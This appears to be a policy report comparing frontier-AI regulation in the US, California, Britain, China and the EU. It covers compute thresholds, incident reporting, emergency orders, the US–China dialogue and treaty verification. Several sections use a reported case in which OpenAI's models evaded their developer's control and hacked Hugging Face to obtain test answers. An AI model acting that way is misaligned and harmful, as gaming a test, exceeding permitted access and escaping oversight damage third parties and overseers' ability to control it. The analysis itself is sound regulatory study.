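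H.R. 9925 doesn't require an injury for loss of control to count, but it doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The paper, which was not written by a lawyer, recommends that Congress write that interpretation into the bill. If OpenAI could still shut its agents down, it could argue that it never lost control.

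The rest of the bill supports the broader reading, which includes unreleased models. The section on state laws refers to "loss of control over a deployed model", but the main definition isn't limited to deployed models.

The federal deadline could have come earlier than 24 July. The 72 hours start once a developer has reason to believe an incident has happened. If the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May already showed a model out of control, the report was due then. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company more room to say it wasn't yet sure.

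Even a report filed on time might have told officials little, because the bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Any further contents are left to regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the government would get no subpoena or other investigative powers, unlike the board that investigates American air crashes. This overstates the problem for the largest developers, because the Under Secretary could order an extra IVO assessment after an incident, and the IVO would have a right of access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. The criticism is fair for smaller developers, which have no IVO.

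Britain's October AI clause would do almost the reverse. It would let officials ask questions but wouldn't require the developer to report anything first. Officials would have to learn of the breach from the hacked company, the press or an announcement by the developer. Hugging Face hosts other people's models and software, so a British equivalent might count as a cloud provider and have to report an attack that seriously affected its service.

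China's generative AI measures don't apply to models that haven't been offered to the public. Its general cybersecurity rules are stricter, and since November 2025 they have required most network operators to report larger incidents within four hours. A Chinese company hacked by an AI model might therefore have had to report the incident before the model's developer knew anything was wrong.

### Could the Commerce Secretary have stopped the models?

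An emergency order under H.R. 9925 requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines by what might happen rather than by the damage so far. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The definition lists both kinds of conduct, so that part would have been easy to show, and the argument would have been about the scale of the potential harm.

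The Secretary could reasonably have argued that models that would break into one company for test answers might next break into a hospital network or a bank, with far worse results. OpenAI could reasonably have replied that the models had a narrow aim and that it had already contained them. The Secretary would have needed only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order, so an order in the first days looks possible. The order would have been harder to defend after OpenAI shut the test down, because the Secretary must lift an order when the danger has passed.

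The bill lets the Secretary restrict one use of a model, or allow a use only with specified safeguards, so the order needn't have covered everything OpenAI was doing. An order served on 22 July could have left customers' access alone and banned only hacking tests on machines with a route to the internet. It would have lapsed by 5 September unless a final order replaced it. Such a narrow order would take little effort to obey and would be much easier to justify in court than a shutdown.

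The bill would not have required the Secretary to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on. Only an IVO must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and the paper estimates that about five companies are large enough to need an IVO.

### A large developer in Washington but not in Sacramento

Suppose an independent company has trained a frontier model. It earned $450 million last calendar year and has spent $5 billion on AI over the past 36 months.

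In California it has only the lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million. The $5 billion makes no difference.

Under the federal bill, the same company is a large developer because its revenue is above $50 million and its AI spending is above $1 billion. It would have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and register, but it would not need an IVO.

The timing differs too. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in June counts as large from the following January. The federal test is applied on the first day of every month and covers the previous 36 months. After the bill's first-year grace period, a company that first met the test on 1 June would have until 30 August to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

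The case for a revenue test is that it spares startups and covers companies that can afford an audit. SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy, say the state should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is also easy to check from a company's accounts. But a model can be dangerous before it earns any revenue, and a laboratory can operate on investors' money for years.

The federal drafters have partly accepted this criticism. In the June draft, even the basic duties applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. *Congress moves at tech pace* called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion. The July bill dropped the revenue condition for the lowest tier, so a developer with little revenue would have to report incidents as soon as it trained a frontier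 model.

The author says the new spending test also puts such laboratories in the higher tiers, but the bill requires both revenue and spending. The higher tiers would therefore cover a company with $60 million in revenue and $5 billion in spending, but not one with no revenue. Congress could fix this by making $1 billion in AI spending enough by itself, since a laboratory that can spend that much can pay an auditor.

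### Does computing power still track capability?

A computing threshold works if models trained with more computing are usually more capable, which is true over long periods. But work published in 2025 describes several models that were much more capable than expected from the computing used to train them, and all of them are a problem for a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

One reason is that developers have become more efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning that followed added comparatively little.

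Even within one company, a more capable model can take less computing to train. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than the older, less capable GPT-4.5. Epoch expected this to be temporary because OpenAI was likely to scale up again.

A model can also do better if it spends longer on each answer, but both American texts count only the computing used in training, not this *run-time* computing. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues further trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems. This took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips, or roughly 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold. They then made the model keep reasoning when it would have stopped, and its score on a hard mathematics contest rose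 from 50 to 57 percent. A contest score is weak evidence of what a model could do with weapons or hacking. But a developer could also make a model that is good at finding software flaws reason for longer, without adding to the operations that either text counts.

The federal bill partly addresses this by counting a new feature as a "substantial modification" if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A setting that let a model work on a problem for hours might qualify, and the developer would then have to publish a new transparency report. This rule applies only to models already above the threshold.

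Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, is the most awkward problem. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1, to train a set of smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several reasoning tests. If one company uses 5 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and another distills it into a small one using 10^25, the small model may keep much of the large one's skill at particular tasks. But it isn't a frontier model under either American text, because the large model's training doesn't count toward the small model's total.

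An emergency order under H.R. 9925 can cover distilled models, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who had distilled the model independently.

According to estimates available in October 2026, every released Chinese model fell below the threshold. SB 53 therefore imposes no duties on their developers for releasing them, even in California, and neither would H.R. 9925.

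### The first-filter defense

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends computing thresholds as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. It advises against using them alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Developers can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in later tests, which can miss them.

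Evidence also suggests that large training runs still matter despite gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help more as models get bigger. Small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If that pattern continues, the most capable new models should still come from developers with enormous amounts of computing power.

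Calling the threshold a first filter is a good response to the complaint that it catches harmless models. Developers of those models have to publish a short report, and only those with high revenue have to do much more. But it is a poor response to the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, because neither American text provides for a later review of them.

SB 53 states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. For now, it encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

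H.R. 9925 handles the problem worse because it lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary must set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the computing needed for a dangerous ability fell from 2 × 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes the reverse, letting officials only lower the threshold. It would be better to let them move it in either direction, since a threshold that could only fall might eventually cover ordinary business software.

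When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can know before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on computing power is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A test of a model's actual abilities would match the danger better, but developers couldn't apply it in advance.

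It would be sensible to keep the computing threshold and add a second test that can bring smaller models under the rules. China's draft export controls already do this for a different purpose, with three alternative tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and also lets officials designate smaller ones. An American version could cover any model that performs as well as existing frontier models on agreed tests of hacking or biological skill. It would be seriously difficult to make the tests good enough to survive a legal challenge, but missing a few capable models below the threshold would be better than missing all of them.

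### Same words, different purposes

The American texts share wording because lawmakers copied one another. New York, Illinois and the June federal draft also use the 10^26 threshold, as did Utah's failed HB 286, which would have put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, Broadband Breakfast reported. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to follow any future federal definition as far as it fits the state law's purposes.

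The federal bill and SB 53 define "critical safety incident" differently, and SB 53 itself has two definitions. Suppose a thief steals a frontier model's weights and uses the model to wreck a company's servers, but hurts nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage. The theft would be a critical safety incident under the federal bill, but not under SB 53's reporting rules, because nobody was injured. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own definition, which includes theft that damages property. An employee whose job is to prevent such thefts can therefore qualify for whistleblower protection, even though SB 53 wouldn't require the company to report one.

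The two American texts also have somewhat different purposes. SB 53 is meant to give the public and the government evidence about dangerous models, and it leaves most decisions to the companies. H.R. 9925 would collect much the same evidence so that federal officials could act on it, including through emergency orders, which SB 53 does not provide for. It would also limit what the states can require.

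China's draft export controls use the same 10^26 threshold as California, but for a different purpose. California requires companies to tell the public about a model that passes the threshold, while China would require them to tell the government before the model's core technology leaves the country. The shared threshold is therefore not evidence that the two governments agree about catastrophic risk.

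The four sets of rules sometimes share a purpose even where their wording has nothing in common. The duties that Prime Minister Burnham wants in an international agreement are close to those in H.R. 9925. China's advisory AI Safety Governance Framework covers much the same dangers as SB 53.

A developer could reuse most of its Californian safety framework to comply with the federal bill if it passed. In Britain, the developer could show the framework to AISI, though no law would require this. The framework would be of little use for a Chinese filing, which would need thousands of test questions on politics, discrimination and privacy.

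## What could join them into a fuller regime, or drive them apart?

A fuller regime would let officials in one country rely on what officials in another have learned about a model. It would need common definitions, incident reports shared with other governments, audits accepted in more than one jurisdiction, the power to halt a dangerous model, and a way to check whether foreign developers comply. Governments have built pieces of all five but have not joined them together.

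| Part | What exists in early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | American state laws share the 10^26 threshold and much of their wording | The EU uses 10^25; Britain and China have no matching legal terms |
| Shared incident reports | California may pass reports to the federal government; the US and China have agreed to set up an incident channel | A duty to tell other governments |
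| Recognized audits | California must accept comparable audits where practicable | A duty on any country to accept a foreign audit |
| Power to halt a model | The EU can have a model withdrawn from its market; China can suspend a public service | A clear power over models used only inside a company |
| Checks across borders | EU officials can examine foreign models sold in the EU; Britain's AISI tests them if developers agree | A right to inspect a foreign laboratory |

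### What Brussels adds

The European Union has more of these parts in force than any of the four places in the comparison. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, its developer must normally test it, reduce its "systemic" risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A foreign company has the same duties if it offers the model in the EU.

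The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, which experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. The safety chapter requires a written framework covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 covers roughly the first three, so a company that has written a good framework for the EU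 has already done most of the work needed to comply with SB 53.

If a company used one framework everywhere, a promise written to satisfy the European Commission could become enforceable by California's attorney general, because SB 53 makes large developers follow the framework they publish. That would join the two systems without any agreement between them. But the risk of enforcement also gives a cautious company a reason to publish less detail in California and keep the rest for its confidential reports to the Commission.

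Incident reports are harder to combine. The European code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The five-day rule seems to fit the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI could dispute whether it covers an unreleased model. SB 53's equivalence clause allows only federal substitutes, so a developer that had reported an incident fully to the EU would still have to file in California. The legislature could fix this by letting the state accept a copy of the European report.

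Europe's influence depends on companies wanting to sell there. The Act gives the Commission little power over a model that is never offered in the EU, and a developer can put off complying by postponing its European release. The US government may also push back. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

### Testing institutes and technical standards

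Government testing institutes began cooperating before most of these laws existed. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members included Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The wider network has since run joint exercises to find out why institutes can get different results when testing the same model.

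Without this work, an audit done in one country can't count in another. An American auditor's finding that a model can't help make a pathogen is useful in London only if British officials trust the test. But the institutes depend on their governments' goodwill, as AISI found when the Trump administration blocked foreign testing of new American models.

Britain also wants to lead on standards. Narayan said in October that AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping a common understanding of them, and that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Even the US and China may compare testing methods. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

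A shared test could enter several legal systems through technical standards, without a treaty. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they use international standards, the EU's Act presumes that companies following its official standards comply, and Chinese regulators rely on standards for filings. Existing international standards can't serve this purpose, however. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage AI and includes no test of what a frontier model can do. Institutes would also have to keep the most sensitive test questions secret, since a good test of biological weapons skills would partly reveal what a weapon-maker needs to know.

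### The US–China dialogue

The US and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, in New York (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that days later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another dialogue in November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

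United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the US-China AI dialogue was set for 27 November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

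Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. The idea is not entirely new, since President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding is broader but less clear, because armies already use software in thousands of smaller decisions and Bessent's account doesn't say what counts as involvement.

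The incident channel matters more for frontier developers. InfoCom reported that the White House announcement gave no starting date and left unclear which incidents would trigger a message and what the message would contain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed alerts when an AI agent gets unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

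Triolo's trigger would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but Chan's, which is much higher, probably wouldn't have. The lower trigger would be more useful because a warning helps most before serious harm occurs, such as a hospital losing power, but it would also mean telling a rival about many embarrassing failures. A sensible compromise would be to report a lesser incident only if the system might have reached the other country's networks.

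Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither has a national rule designed for incidents like the Hugging Face breach. If an American laboratory lost control of a model, the US government might learn of it from the company, from California or from the victim, and might have no information to send to China in time. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would help the international channel as well as domestic regulators, which is a good argument for passing that part of the bill even if the rest stalls.

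Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can produce, VOA reported. There is some reason to agree with him, because the dialogue took place within the trade consultations and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks could easily end too.

### What pulls the two countries apart

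Bessent sees no conflict between safety talks and competition. He said that America "must stay ahead" in AI, while Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but he told the same summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which leaves little room for an international inspector.

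Chinese officials object to a different kind of agreement, one that would slow AI development. In September the foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against spreading panic, according to Ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). Beijing has an obvious reason to be suspicious, since a freeze at present levels would benefit whoever is ahead. It also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

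Chips are the most immediate source of friction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centers. China's commerce ministry has called such rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI industry and also objects to US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Congress may go further with the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar Chinese users from buying the most advanced chips or renting them remotely, Lau and colleagues reported.

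A permanent ban would make a later bargain harder, because access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for letting inspectors see how it uses them. Supporters of the ban may argue that China would take the chips and evade the inspections, and the recent smuggling allegations make that a reasonable fear. Still, Congress could keep the controls strict and let a president relax them under a verified agreement.

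Some of the technology for enforcing chip controls would also help verify a treaty. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Inspectors could use the same checks to determine whether a country had declared all its large data centers.

Chinese law may obstruct this kind of checking. The US warned in an advisory of 30 November that companies complying with American sanctions or export controls could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations. It also described risks for firms that investigate their supply chains, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. China says the rules are defensive and target no particular country. Even so, a private auditor might hesitate to trace the chips in a Chinese data center without written permission from Beijing.

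### Could anyone verify a limit on AI?

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry and, finally, global cooperation. Scientists and former heads of government launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. Trump and Xi's spoken understanding on military AI has no means of enforcement.

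Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and place any cluster with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. In practice, an H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second when training a model. Sixteen of them running for a year would perform

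16 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

and would need about five years to reach the limit. A cheat with one hidden cluster of that size would get nowhere quickly. But the limit is also far below what companies already do. DeepSeek's R1, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would have broken it.

A higher limit on training compute would be easier to police. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, which might draw 40 megawatts including cooling. A data center that size is hard to hide from satellites, the power company and the chip supplier. Inspectors would have more trouble telling what the chips are doing, because the same machines can train a banned model or answer customers' questions.

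In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check how a model was trained. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the records matched the log, which would take far less computing than repeating the entire run. The method still needs secure chips and a reliable inventory of where they are, and neither exists yet on the necessary scale.

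An agreement limited to computing power would also miss progress from better algorithms and distillation, so it would need regular revision. It could still be useful, because slowing only the largest projects would allow more time to study them.

Financial auditing offers a modest precedent for inspections in China. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities stopped American regulators from fully inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022, under that pressure, China let the inspectors in. Chinese AI laboratories depend much less on the American market, and their secrets are more sensitive than accounting records, so the same threat would work less well.

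### Four paths

Most frontier developers are American, so what happens in the United States will largely decide what other governments can join up with.

Congress could set minimum federal rules that states could exceed, as Trahan's rewrite proposes. National reporting would give the US government information to share with the UK and China, while California could keep experimenting with stricter rules. Public support from at least four Republican senators for a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force would be a sign that this could happen. A vote in the Democratic House would be weaker evidence, because Trahan can probably win one without Republican help.

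A federal ceiling would give foreign governments a single set of American rules to compare with their own, but states could no longer fix gaps in those rules. Democrats would want strong federal duties in exchange, so a ceiling now depends on a bargain between the parties. The clearest sign of one would be a clause overriding state frontier laws in a bill that both parties' leaders support, such as a formal version of the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft. The final text of this year's defense bill could include such a clause early on, but that is unlikely.

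States could also converge without Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They think states may move faster than Congress. The sign of convergence would be a second large state requiring annual audits, as Illinois does, and agreeing to accept an Illinois audit. California could do this by the summer. Convergence among states looks like the most likely path for 2027, because it doesn't need Trump's signature and none of the three experts on Keith's December panel expected Congress to settle the matter soon. But if the new state laws conflict, companies will have a better case for a federal ceiling.

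An AI disaster could speed the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act through Congress, as the WorldCom scandal did for the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a regulator for auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley bills had moved slowly since Enron's collapse in late 2001, but President Bush signed the law 35 days after WorldCom disclosed its fraud on 25 June 2002. The signal would be congressional leaders taking an existing AI bill straight to the floor within weeks of a deadly incident.

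That speed is a good reason to fix the drafts now. In an emergency, Congress would probably pass whatever text was ready, including the FRONTIER Act's muddled definition of "imminent". A disaster could also damage international cooperation if governments blamed each other's companies. Bessent has already said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, although OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

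### Dates to watch

Britain's next King's Speech will probably come in spring or summer 2027, since the current session opened in May 2026 and sessions usually last about a year. A frontier AI bill in the speech would be the clearest sign that ministers had stopped waiting for other countries. China's National People's Congress normally opens its annual session around 5 March. The government's work report and the Standing Committee's report to that session may say more about an AI law, but the detailed legislative plan could come weeks later.

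| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Final text of the US defense bill | Chip controls; any clause on state AI laws |
| 7 December 2026 | California's new legislature meets | Bills based on the November recommendations |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet | A starting date or written terms for the incident channel |
| 31 December 2026 | White House deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors | Which companies comply, and what they publish |
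| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect; annual reporting duties begin in California | The first public figures on incidents |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress begins and old bills lapse | Whether Trahan's new bill has a Republican sponsor |
| 4 January 2027 | Xavier Becerra becomes governor of California | A call for a special session |
| 10 January 2027 | US–China trade truce expires | Whether the AI talks survive a trade dispute |
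| March 2027 | China's annual legislative session | A named AI bill or a date for a first reading |
| 1 May 2027 | California's criteria for auditors are due | Whether foreign and out-of-state auditors can qualify |
| Probably spring or summer 2027 | UK King's Speech | A bill on frontier AI |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models released before August 2025 | Whether companies update or withdraw older models |
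| During 2027 | UK presidency of the G20 | A "Manchester Compact" with reporting or testing duties |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's annual audits begin | Whether other states accept the results |
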